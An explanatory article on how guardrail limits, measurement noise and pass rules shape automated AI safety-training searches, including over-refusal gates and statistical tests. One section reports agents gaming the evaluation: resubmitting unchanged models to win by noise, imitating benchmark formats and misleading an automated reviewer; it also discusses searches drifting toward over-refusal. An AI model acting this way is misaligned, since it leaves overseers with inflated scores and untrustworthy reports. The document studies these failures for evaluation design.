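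Some submissions that failed the over-refusal gate scored far higher than the winner. The GLM submission that scored 48.02 did better than the winner on nine of the ten kinds of harm and worse on the tenth, child safety. It closed 57.8% of the gap on self-harm, compared with 13.3% for the winner, and 43.2% on helping with harmful tasks, compared with 9.4%. It failed the gate with an over-refusal rating of 1.871, and every submission that scored between it and the winner failed the same gate.

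On Qwen, all 12 rejected submissions that outscored the winner failed the over-refusal gate. The top four also lost too much ability at school-level maths, so their best score, 54.42, overstates what loosening the refusal limit alone would have gained. The best submission rejected only for over-refusal scored 42.81, about four points above the winner, with a refusal rating of 1.034.

Over-refusal was the binding limit in both runs. The gate against making any one kind of harm significantly worse had almost no effect, rejecting two submissions on GLM and none on Qwen. Reducing harm in general conflicted with answering harmless requests, but the ten kinds of harm didn't trade off much against one another, since 116 of the GLM submissions and 141 of the Qwen submissions improved all ten.

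Both searches slowed down, as one would expect once the slack was gone. The best passing score on GLM rose from 11.19 in the first two hours to 17.13 by the end of the first day, but gained only 4.5 points over the next six days. The Qwen search found its best solution on the third day, and none of the next 112 submissions, made over 80 hours, beat it. The slowdown is weak evidence by itself, because a search would also slow down if good ideas had run out. Chen and colleagues also caution that 21.61 is just where a week of searching stopped. A better method might reduce harm further without more refusals, which would raise the whole curve S(d) rather than move along it.

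### When a single benchmark sets the score

Chen and colleagues saw a similar tendency to refuse in an experiment on jailbreaks. They ran three teams of eight agents, all training the small model Phi-4-mini, and gave each team one safety benchmark to improve. The capability and over-refusal gates still applied. The teams proposed 1,188 methods, then trained and scored 453 of them, and 405 passed.

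The large HarmBench advantage of methods that failed the over-refusal gate, mentioned earlier, comes from this experiment. The difference was about as large on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, where rejected methods closed 95.2% of the gap and accepted ones 43.1%. These figures show that a search on these benchmarks would favor over-refusal without the gate, but they compare two groups of methods, so they don't show how much any one method would have gained by refusing more. Chen and colleagues report no such difference for JailbreakBench, the third team's benchmark, so the limit may have mattered less there.

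The gate didn't ensure that accepted gains would generalize. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks it hadn't trained towards, the average change for every team was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

A single-benchmark run on prompt injection gave a more mixed result. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark and 69.4% on another that tests agents that use tools. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means it did worse than the untrained model. A limit on refusals rules out one shortcut, but it can't make up for an objective that covers too little.

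### Ten winners and one falling score

In the ten original searches, which used smaller models, MMLU scores stayed flat or rose for eight of the ten reported methods, and scores on GSM8K, the maths test, did so for seven. Scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell for all ten, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination).

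With 200 questions, the gate rejects a method only if its score drops by more than about 11 to 13 points. Half the reported methods therefore lost most or all of what the gate allows on this test. Some of the runs share a starting model, and therefore any error in its baseline, but drops this large in half the runs are hard to attribute to chance.

The agents tried to prevent this. The best deception method used part of its training data to teach the model to keep obeying formatting instructions, so that learning to resist user pressure wouldn't teach it to ignore instructions in general. The reported deception method still lost at least 9.5 points.

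In its summary, Anthropic writes that Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". In the online version of their paper, Chen and colleagues make the weaker claim that the methods worked while "largely preserving" general capability, which fits the IFEval results better. They say more directly in an appendix that their gate rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged.

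### Is it wrong to end at the limit?

One could reply that a winner at the limit is what the team asked for. If the team would truly accept a loss of five exam points, it should want the candidate at d = 5. Stopping at 4 would give up 0.08 of safety to save a point the team had said it could spare.

This reply is sound when the team set the limit at a level it considered acceptable. The over-refusal limit in the larger runs comes close to that. It was meant to stop the model from refusing harmless requests measurably more often than before training, and the winners added few refusals. The GLM winner averaged 1.047 over 548 conversations, for a total about 26 rating points above the lowest possible, compared with 6 for the untrained model. If a typical unnecessary refusal is rated 5, the winner refused unnecessarily in six or seven conversations and the untrained model in one or two. On the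 same assumption, the submission that scored 48.02 would have done so in about 120.

Many limits are backstops instead. A team sets them where a result would be plainly unacceptable and expects most results to be much better. The SemEval organisers set their MMLU threshold to keep out trivial solutions, and they never said they would be satisfied with a model that had lost a quarter of its score. The IFEval limit is also a backstop, since it depends on the smallest drop that can be detected with 200 questions. A model that loses 12 points newly fails about one in eight requests of this kind, which users may well notice. A backstop can work well when people propose a few methods and don't aim for the limit. After a search through hundreds of methods, results near the backstop become normal.

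A team can test its limit by asking whether it would be happy for every winning candidate to land exactly on it. The multiplier makes the question more precise. In the worked example, the last bit of permitted loss raised safety by 0.07 per exam point. If the team thinks an exam point is worth 0.1 of safety, that gain was too small and the limit is too loose. The team could tighten the limit, or keep it and subtract 0.1 from the score for every exam point lost. With that penalty, the best candidate has d = 3.7, and the limit of 5 is a backstop again.

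Nguyen and Tran-Thanh try a related remedy, a penalty that begins to rise just inside the cap and climbs steeply around it. This moves the system's choices slightly further inside the cap, but it also allows small violations that add enough helpfulness.

Pushing a method to the limit may also add little safety. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit, where lower scores are safer, on methods from different places on the leaderboard. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, against 7.5 for the untrained model. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 2.5, 2.1 and 8.7. They tested four methods per failure, too few to tell whether the gains level off. If they do, a team could choose a lower-ranked method that sits further from the guardrail limit and lose very little real safety.

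Ending at the limit is also right only if the guardrail metrics cover the abilities that matter. If Chen and colleagues had tested only MMLU and GSM8K, at least five of their ten reported methods would have shown no capability loss, even though instruction-following had declined in every one.

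## How noise lets failing candidates through

The best candidates tend to be close to the limit, so a small measurement error can turn a fail into a pass. A long search gives such errors many chances to occur and tends to select a candidate that benefited from one.

### One limit and twenty tries

A model's true accuracy p is the share it would get right of all the questions an exam could have asked. If the exam uses n of those questions, picked at random, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

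√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a candidate must score at least 60% on a 500-question exam, and its true accuracy is 58%. The standard error of its score is √(0.58 × 0.42/500), or about 2.2 points. To pass, it must score at least 2 points above its true accuracy, which is 0.91 standard errors. Under a normal approximation, the probability of that is 0.18.

If a search tries 20 such candidates and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.82²⁰, or 98%. On average, between three and four pass. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and the probability that any of the 20 wrongly passes falls to about 4%.

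| True accuracy | One candidate passes, 500 questions | At least one of 20 passes, 500 questions | One candidate passes, 5,000 questions | At least one of 20 passes, 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2% | 22% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 57% | 8.8% | 84% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 58% | 18% | 98% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 59% | 32% | over 99.9% | 7.5% | 79% |

Lengthening the exam mainly reduces how badly a false pass can break the limit. Twenty candidates at 59% will still usually produce a false pass, and a search that works near the limit will find plenty of such candidates, but each one breaks the limit by only one point.

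A longer search makes it more likely that a failing candidate will pass. A candidate at 55% has only about a 1% chance of passing the 500-question exam, but if a search tries 200 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. A team that expands its search tenfold and keeps the same exam should expect more violations and worse ones.

### Why the winner is often a false pass

Suppose a search produces 20 candidates at 61%, which are feasible, and 20 at 58%, which aren't. On the 500-question exam, a candidate at 61% passes with probability 0.68. The gate therefore lets through about 13.5 feasible candidates and 3.7 infeasible ones on average, so about 21% of the candidates that pass are false passes.

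If safety were unrelated to exam accuracy, the winner would also be a false pass about 21% of the time. But candidates can often score higher on safety by giving up exam points, which is why the team needed a limit. If every candidate at 58% is safer than every candidate at 61%, the search returns a false pass whenever the gate lets at least one 58% candidate through, which happens 98% of the time.

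In real groups, the safety scores would overlap. The middle row below assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the infeasible group is one standard deviation safer on average.

| Safety of the infeasible group | Probability that the winner is a false pass, 500 questions | Same, 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The same on average | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| One standard deviation higher on average | 0.58 | 0.01 |
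| Higher for every candidate | 0.98 | 0.04 |

A gate can therefore classify most candidates correctly and still return the wrong winner most of the time. Its error rate over all candidates doesn't show this, because ranking the passing candidates by safety tends to put false passes at the top. The same gate also rejects about a third of the feasible candidates, and adding a margin to the threshold to reduce false passes would reject more of them.

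The share of passes that are false also depends on the mix of candidates. If the search produced 100 candidates at 58% and 10 at 61%, about 18 infeasible candidates and 7 feasible ones would pass the gate.

Operations researchers see a similar effect in chance-constrained problems, where a plan has to work in, say, 90% of possible scenarios. A standard approach is to sample some scenarios and find the best plan that works in 90% of them. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on packing, matching and route-finding problems. The plans often scored very well on the objective but frequently missed the required rate on a separate set of scenarios. Some had qualified only because the sample contained too few of the scenarios in which they fail, and the solver selected them because they scored best among the plans that passed.

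Their own method generates candidate plans without using the scenarios that later decide which plans pass. A stricter version, which guarantees a feasible plan with a chosen probability, met the requirement on every problem they tried. On average, its objective value was at most 0.64% worse than that of the best feasible plan any method found. These problems have exact simulators that need little compute and can check a plan against a huge number of scenarios, so a team training language models shouldn't expect the same protection with so small a loss.

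### When every candidate takes the same exam

The 98% figure assumes that the candidates' errors are independent of each other, but a search usually tests every candidate on the same questions. Chen and colleagues drew their 700 capability questions once and used them for every method, target model and alignment failure.

If those questions happen to be easy for one model, they will probably be easy for similar models. The candidates' errors then have a common part, which changes the chance of a false pass among 20 candidates at 58%:

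| Share of the error variance common to all candidates | At least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Half | 70% |
| All | 18% |

The average number of false passes is about 3.7 in all three cases. Sharing the exam makes a search less likely to have any false passes, but a search that does have them tends to have more. In the extreme case, all 20 candidates pass or fail together.

The middle row may be a reasonable guide. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and each new version had to beat the current one on a small set of questions. The competing rewrites shared 40% to 56% of the noise variance in these comparisons. Retrained models may differ from one another more or less than rewritten instructions do.

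Testing both models on the same questions also helps when a limit is relative to the starting model. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), models with similar overall accuracy tend to get the same questions right, so comparing them question by question removes much of the noise. Only the questions on which the two models differ add noise. Suppose training changes whether the model is right on 10% of 500 questions and lowers its accuracy by two points. The measured difference then has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 3.1 if the two models answered separate sets of questions. However, any luck in the starting model's answers still affects every comparison.

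A search can also adapt to a reused exam without any agent seeing a question. A candidate that passes partly by luck becomes the basis for later ones, which may inherit whatever suited it to those questions. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions, the current instruction scored an average of 7.6 points higher on the reused questions than on a separate set in the first three rounds, and 13.6 points higher in rounds 11 to 20. With 256 questions, the gap grew from 0.0 to 1.7 points. These loops selected for the score itself, whereas a gate that returns only pass or fail gives a search less information to adapt to.

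Drawing new questions for every round would prevent this adaptation, but it would also give failing candidates a new chance to pass by luck each round. Hu and Tang tried it in one setting, with three runs. With new questions, the loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16, but their true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is too little evidence for a general rule, but it fits the arithmetic above, because new questions make the errors more independent and so move a search from the 70% row towards the 98% row.

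### Noise from answers, training and judges

The standard-error formula covers only some of the noise that can affect a verdict.

| What varies | What averages it out |
|---|---|
| Which questions are on the exam | More questions |
| The model's answer to the same question | More answers to each question |
| The model that the same training method produces | More training runs |
| The judge's rating of the same answer | More ratings of each answer |

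When a model answers each question once, the formula covers the first two rows together, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls data noise and prediction noise. Rerunning the same questions averages out only the prediction noise, so a model that was helped by the choice of questions will be helped again.

Answers can vary even when the software always picks the model's most probable next word. Hu and Tang tested one unchanged instruction on the same 600 GSM8K questions in many runs, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. The likely cause is that the server groups requests differently each time, which slightly changes the calculations, and these changes can add up over a long answer. With a minimum of 62%, the instruction would have passed in some runs and failed in others.

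Training adds variation because it involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed controls these choices. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which describes a research agent for aerospace control problems, warns that the best result from a single seed can be a fluke. Its system measures how much results vary between seeds before crediting any improvement, and it requires the result to be feasible on every seed.

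Whether this variation counts as error depends on whether the team is approving a model or a method. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) separates two standard deviations. σ is the spread across repeated evaluations of one fixed result, and τ is the spread in true quality across results from independent runs of the same method. Only σ matters if the team will use the model it tested, but if it will train another model with the winning method, the relevant variance is τ² + σ².

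Suppose a method's models average 58%, with a standard deviation of three points across seeds. A 500-question exam adds measurement noise of 2.2 points, which brings the total standard deviation to 3.7 points. A single model from this method then passes the 60% limit with probability 0.30, compared with 0.18 from exam noise alone. Using 5,000 questions lowers the probability only to 0.26, because a longer exam doesn't reduce the variation between seeds.

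The three-point figure is an assumption, but not an extreme one. Zeng and colleagues ran seven methods for improving the prompts, notes and supporting software of AI agents, usually eight times per setting. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. Evaluation noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks and up to 4.5 on a fourth. These methods don't retrain the model, so a team that retrains its model should measure its own variation.

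When a guardrail metric is a judge's rating, the gate has to allow for noise in that rating. Over-refusal was rated this way in Chen and colleagues' larger runs. The untrained GLM model averaged 1.011 over 548 conversations, and the limit was 1.024. If the judge changed its rating of one conversation from 1 to 10, the average would rise by 0.016, which is more than the gap between the untrained model and the limit.

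A team can isolate a judge's inconsistency by having it rate the same answers several times. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) does this, with a model rating each of 1,086 pieces of creative writing five times. Repeated ratings don't remove a consistent bias, though, such as always mistaking a polite clarifying question for a refusal.

### How much selection inflates a score

Hu and Tang's main experiment measured what happens when a search keeps whatever scores best. Small Qwen models started from a one-sentence instruction. In each of 20 rounds, the model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored them on n questions and replaced the current instruction with the best one if it scored higher. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions the loop never used. They fixed the design and hypotheses in writing before the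 runs began.

Their formula for the expected overstatement of the best candidate's gain, on a fresh set of questions, is

(1 − h) × σ_w × κ

Here σ_w is the standard deviation of the measured gains after removing the noise common to all candidates, and h is the share of the remaining variance that reflects real differences. κ (kappa) is the typical gap, in standard deviations, between the best of several random draws and their average. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If σ_w is five points and half the variance is real, the best of four looks about 2.6 points better than it is, and the best of sixteen about 4.4. This overestimate shrinks with more questions, because they reduce the noise, and grows with more candidates.

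The formula describes the best candidate whether or not the loop adopts it. When most proposals do harm, the expected overstatement is larger if only adopted candidates are counted, because many of them passed by luck. In most of Hu and Tang's settings, 4% to 39% of the proposals after the first rewrite were real improvements. For changes adopted in the first round with 16 questions, a version of the model that accounts for this effect predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points. The observed average was 9.1, though predictions for individual settings were off by up to about six points.

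By the end of the runs, the loops' own scores were higher than their accuracy on the separate questions by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Task and model size | 16 questions | 64 questions | 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type, 1.5 billion parameters | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Sorting questions by type, 7 billion | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Sorting bank customers' messages, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
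| School maths, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

Reported gains exceeded true gains by 13 to 20 points in loops with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points in loops with 256. On the bank messages, the average reported gain with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

More capable tools have the same problem. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, starting from an already good prompt. With 16 validation questions, it reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 questions, it reported gains of 3.0 and 3.7 points, but the true gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

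Selection can do little better than chance when the real differences between candidates are small. Zeng and colleagues built a pool of 100 written skills for coding agents and compared ways of choosing between them. When they compared two skills and picked the one that did better in a single attempt per task, they chose the truly better skill 49.7% of the time. Of the skills this rule accepted as improvements, an estimated 62% (±43 percentage points) made the agent worse.

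### What carries over to a limit

Hu and Tang measured 13 to 20 points of inflation on an objective, so their figures don't apply directly to a guardrail metric. Their loops picked the highest score, so more luck on that score always improved a candidate's chance of being picked. A search with a guardrail ranks candidates by safety and requires only that the exam score reach the limit. A failing candidate needs only enough luck to reach that limit, and extra luck doesn't improve its rank.

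One of their calculations does apply here. If a candidate's true score is one standard error below the limit but its measured score passes, the measurement is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. On the 500-question exam, a candidate with a true accuracy of 57.8% that passes the 60% limit will have a measured accuracy of about 61.2% on average. Passing the limit by a small margin is therefore weak evidence that a candidate is feasible.

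A fixed limit, such as 60%, also gets no harder to pass after lucky candidates get through, so it lacks a protection that Hu and Tang's loops may have had. When a loop adopts a lucky instruction, later versions have to beat its inflated score. This may explain why, with 16 questions, changes adopted later overstated their gains by an average of 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the model for fresh questions would predict.

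The formula applies more directly to the safety score, because that is the score the search maximises. Chen and colleagues warn that their best result for each failure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores and so is biased upwards. In a search with a guardrail, noise can raise both the safety score that puts the winner first and the exam score that makes it eligible.

### Resubmitting in the hope of a better score

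An agent that understands this can exploit it by resubmitting the same model unchanged. If each submission gets an independent error, a model at 58% has a 63% chance of passing the 500-question exam at least once in five tries and an 87% chance in ten.

Chen and colleagues found agents rerunning the same model in the hope that noise would produce a higher safety score. After each run, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every case it flagged. The review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), and 26 of the 39 involved this kind of rerunning. One agent described scoring as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that replication was the rational move.

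Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. Chen and colleagues did not report any of the 39 as the method for any failure.

Ten of the 39 cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the automated reviewer, with some cases in more than one group. An agent can imitate the format of a guardrail benchmark as easily as that of an objective benchmark, and doing so doesn't rely on noise. One agent planned to describe its formatting exercises so that they wouldn't look like copies of the categories in IFEval, one of the three capability tests.

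The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor could detect, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to hide it. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) says automated research loops that pursue a single score are known to game it by changing seeds or narrowing the validation data. The system it describes, which does research on robot navigation, keeps a permanent record of each experiment's prediction and outcome, which makes failed attempts harder to forget.

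Rerunning a model is good practice if the researcher reports the average. It becomes cheating only when the researcher keeps the best result and ignores the rest. A gate that accepts any single passing attempt also counts the best result and ignores the rest, whatever the agent intended.

Agents searching honestly can also come close to resubmitting the same model many times. When they copy the leading method and adjust one setting, they produce a series of similar models, each trained separately and with its own set of answers. In Chen and colleagues' sycophancy run, 98% of the methods trained models in the same basic way. Their data and settings differed, but a group of them just outside a limit would still get many chances to pass. Because the agents aren't trying to cheat, a monitor that checks for bad intentions wouldn't catch this.

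## Choosing the pass rule: who gets the benefit of the doubt

If the limit is 60% and a model scores 59% or 61% on a 500-question exam, the score alone can't show whether the model is truly within the limit. A pass rule decides in advance whether such a model passes or fails. Choosing the rule means choosing which mistake to make more often, passing a model that breaks the limit or rejecting one that meets it.

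### Three rules for the same exam

| Rule | A candidate passes if its measured value is | Score needed, limit 60%, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | at or above the limit | 60.0% |
| Lenient | not significantly below the limit | 56.4% |
| Strict | significantly above the limit | 63.6% |

"Significantly" here means by more than 1.645 standard errors. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 60% will score that far above the limit 5% of the time by chance, and that far below it another 5%. The standard error for such a model is 2.2 points, so the two cut-offs are 56.4% and 63.6%.

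The strict rule, which is the non-inferiority test that drug regulators use, fails a candidate unless the data show that it is within the limit. The lenient rule passes a candidate unless the data show that it is outside the limit.

| True accuracy | Plain | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 58% | 18% | 77% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 62% | 82% | over 99% | 23% |
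| 65% | 99% | over 99.9% | 74% |

A model two points below the limit passes three times in four under the lenient rule. Under the strict rule, a model two points above the limit fails about three times in four, and a model needs a true accuracy of around 67% to pass 95% of the time. Resubmitting an unchanged model is also less worthwhile under the strict rule. A model with a true accuracy of 58% has an 87% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries under the plain rule, but only about a 5% chance under the strict one.

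Each rule implies a judgment about how bad a false pass is compared with a wrong rejection. Suppose that, before the exam, every true accuracy near the limit is equally likely. A model that scores exactly 60% then has an even chance of breaking the limit. At 63.6% the chance is 5%, and at 56.4% it is 95%. A team using the strict rule is therefore acting as if one false pass were as bad as 19 wrong rejections. A team using the lenient rule is acting as if one wrong rejection were as bad as 19 false passes, a ratio few teams would choose if they saw it stated.

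With only 100 questions, the lenient cut-off drops to 51.9% and the strict one rises to 68.1%. A team that wants its candidates to pass therefore has a reason to use fewer questions under the lenient rule and more under the strict one.

### Guard bands and speedrun records

Engineers who check manufactured parts and instruments have the same problem, because a part can measure as within tolerance when it isn't. The standard guide is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM)'s *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also published as ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012). It separates the tolerance, which applies to the true value, from the range of measured values that an inspector will accept. The inspector can set the accepted range to balance the consumer's risk of getting a bad part against the producer's risk of having a good one rejected.

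The gap between the two limits is the guard band. In the exam example, the strict rule puts a guard band of 3.6 points inside the limit, and the lenient rule puts the same band outside it. *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) also defines a ratio, the tolerance divided by the 95% uncertainty of the measurement, which works as a quick check on an exam. If a team allows a loss of three points and its exam is accurate to within 4.3 points, the ratio is 0.7, so the uncertainty is larger than the loss the team wants to detect.

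The NanoGPT speedrun is a public example of the strict rule in machine learning. Entrants compete to train a small language model as fast as possible to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text, where lower is better. Under the rules that *modded nanogpt* gave in early 2025, they must submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that their method's average loss meets the target, so one run below 3.28 isn't enough. The contest also has a track for optimizers, where Prime Intellect says results must clear a statistical noise floor to prevent "seed hacking", which means rerunning with new random seeds until one gets lucky.

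Entrants don't need to collect that much evidence on every idea. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account of one record attempt, describes a first screen of one run per idea, which eliminated about a third of them. The remaining ideas got eight runs each.

### A lenient rule in practice: Anthropic's capability gate

Chen and colleagues used a version of the lenient rule in their ten main searches. Their gate computes a 95% confidence interval for each model's score on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval. It rejects a method only if the trained model's interval lies entirely below the untrained model's on at least one test.

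With 200 to 300 questions per test, the intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points, so the five reported methods that lost 9.5 to 12.0 points on IFEval all passed. The methods for reward hacking and social bias also passed, after losing 10.0 and 5.0 points on GSM8K, respectively. Chen and colleagues write that "the gate rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

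A rough calculation shows how often a method can lower a model's true score and still pass. Suppose an untrained model scores 75% on IFEval, so that the gate rejects a measured drop of more than 12.7 points. If training lowers the true score by 10 points and changes whether the model is right on 20% to 30% of prompts, the method passes about three-quarters of the time or slightly more. If training lowers the true score by 15 points, the method still passes about one time in four.

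Chen and colleagues picked test sizes small enough for all three tests to finish in minutes on one GPU, because the gate has to run again for every method. A lenient rule is reasonable for a quick check that removes badly damaged models, but it becomes a problem when a reader takes "passed the capability gate" to mean that the model kept its capabilities.

### Why overlapping intervals are weak evidence

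Much of this leniency comes from comparing intervals rather than from the number of questions. The table shows how large a measured drop must be to count as significant under each method, again for a model that starts at 75% on 200 questions.

| Comparison, at the two-sided 5% level | Drop needed |
|---|---|
| The two 95% intervals don't overlap | 12.7 points |
| Ordinary test of the difference, ignoring that the questions are the same | 8.9 points |
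| Paired test, 20% of answers changed | 6.1 points |
| Paired test, 10% of answers changed | 4.3 points |

Two 95% confidence intervals separate only when the difference between the scores exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. But two independent errors are rarely both extreme in opposite directions, so the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is smaller than SE₁ + SE₂. When the two standard errors are equal, a drop must be 41% larger to separate the intervals than to be significant in the ordinary test of the difference.

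A paired test gains more, because it counts only the questions on which the two models differ. Let b be the number of questions that only the untrained model got right and c the number that only the trained model got right. The change in accuracy is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

√((b + c) − (c − b)²/n) / n

*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used this formula to compare models before and after fine-tuning on 100 shared questions. The paired standard errors were 18% to 91% as large as the unpaired ones, depending on the model. Because the number of questions needed is proportional to the square of the standard error, pairing can reduce that number by about 17% to 97%. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found margins of error of 15 to 25 points on its separate scores, and concluded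 that readers should compare systems pair by pair instead of checking whether the scores' error ranges overlap.

Chen and colleagues gave every method the same questions, so they could have used a paired test without collecting more data. A drop of 9.5 points on 200 prompts means that the number of prompts the model lost (passed before training but failed after) was 19 more than the number it gained. Even if training had changed the result on about half the prompts, with 59 lost and 40 gained, a one-sided paired test would have given p ≈ 0.035. At the 5% level, the test would have rejected all five methods with the large IFEval drops.

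The better remedy is to state how much loss is acceptable and then require evidence that the true loss is smaller. If the gate rejected every detectable loss, a paired test with 20,000 questions would rule out models for a drop of less than half a point, which most teams would accept in exchange for a safer model.

### How many questions the strict rule needs

Call the largest acceptable loss δ. The strict rule passes a candidate if its measured change is above −δ by at least z_α standard errors. If the candidate is truly no worse than the starting model, and q is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, the standard error is about √(q/n). To pass such a candidate with probability 1 − β, the exam needs about

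n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² q / δ²

questions. With a 5% chance of a false pass at the limit, z_α = 1.645. With an 80% chance of passing an unchanged candidate, z_β = 0.84. The squared sum is then 6.18. If training changes 10% of the answers and the team accepts a loss of two points, n ≈ 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 1,550.

| Acceptable loss δ | 5% of answers changed | 10% changed | 20% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
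| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,200 | 12,400 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,550 | 3,100 |
| 3 points | 340 | 690 | 1,400 |
| 5 points | 120 | 250 | 490 |

Without pairing, the two-point margin would need about 7,400 questions for a model with 60% accuracy. The share q varies with the kind of change. In Hu and Tang's runs, where models rewrote their own instructions, the variance per question, which is close to q, was roughly 0.03 to 0.2. A team can estimate q from a few early candidates before choosing the exam's length.

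The formula assumes that the candidate has lost nothing. If the candidate's true loss is one point, it is only one point inside a two-point margin, so giving it the same 80% chance of passing takes four times as many questions, about 6,200. A search tends to produce winners that are barely within the margin, and these will often fail the strict rule. An agent that has been given the rule therefore has a reason to leave more room within the margin.

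The strict rule can still work with a shorter exam if the margin is wider. With 200 prompts and 10% of answers changed, it could test for a loss of about 5.6 points with the same error rates, less than half the loss that the overlap rule allowed on IFEval.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applies the strict rule to coding models that have been quantized, meaning their weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. It tests whether a quantized version solves nearly as many of 542 tasks as the top version, with a margin of three points, or about 16 tasks. The paper justifies this margin by noting that it is smaller than the smallest gain from moving from a 3-billion to a 7-billion-parameter model, which was 5.2 points. It also reports that its verdicts stay the same for any margin between 2.6 and 3.1 points. A safety team could report the same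 check, since readers will otherwise wonder whether the team picked the margin after seeing the results.

### When many candidates take the test

The 5% in the strict rule applies to one candidate at a time. If 20 candidates sit exactly at the limit and their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of candidates. This keeps the chance of any false pass to at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent, but makes it harder for every candidate to pass.

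| Candidates tested | Chance of error allowed for each | Score needed | Chance that a candidate at 65% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63.6% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 66.2% | 29% |
| 200 | 0.025% | 67.6% | 11% |

Even a small correction for multiple comparisons can change whether a result passes. In the study of compressed coding models, the 3-billion-parameter result had a p-value below 0.001 after Holm's correction, which is somewhat less strict than Bonferroni's. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter results both had corrected p-values of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

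Letting the search use an easier rule and then testing a few finalists on new questions usually takes fewer answers. Suppose 200 candidates take the 500-question exam, producing 100,000 answers. The team then gives up to five finalists a fresh 5,000-question exam and allows a 1% chance of error for each. The pass mark on that exam is 61.6%. A finalist with a true accuracy of 62% passes 71% of the time, and one at 63% passes 98% of the time. This second round takes up to 25,000 answers and needs a correction for five candidates instead of 200.

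The new questions have to stay out of the search. If a finalist fails and an agent uses that result to repair it, the repaired model has to be tested on another set of questions.

Even a small set of fresh questions helps a team estimate how much selection has inflated a score. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that their loops never used. In loops that selected on 16 questions, the reported gain was too high by 10.8 points on average, with a typical error of 15.5 points. Scoring on the fresh questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points, using about a tenth of the resources the search took. An error of 5.7 points is still too large to check a two-point margin, so the confirmation exam above is much longer.

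### Looking at the results before the test is over

A team may want to stop an exam early when the answer seems clear, but an ordinary test isn't designed for repeated checks. If the team checks a 5% test halfway through and again at the end, and accepts a pass at either point, a candidate at the limit passes about 8% of the time instead of 5%. More checks raise that figure.

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, adapts a test that stays valid however often someone looks. It decides whether an AI agent should adopt a proposed change to its own prompt, and it works like a betting game:

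1. The current version and the candidate answer the same question, and the game starts with a stake of 1.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, the stake stays the same.
3. If only the candidate is right, the stake grows by half. If only the current version is right, the stake falls by half.
4. The agent adopts the change as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the questions run out first, it keeps the current version.

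If the candidate is no better than the current version, each bet is fair at best, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. The fastest way to reach 20 is to win eight bets in a row, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

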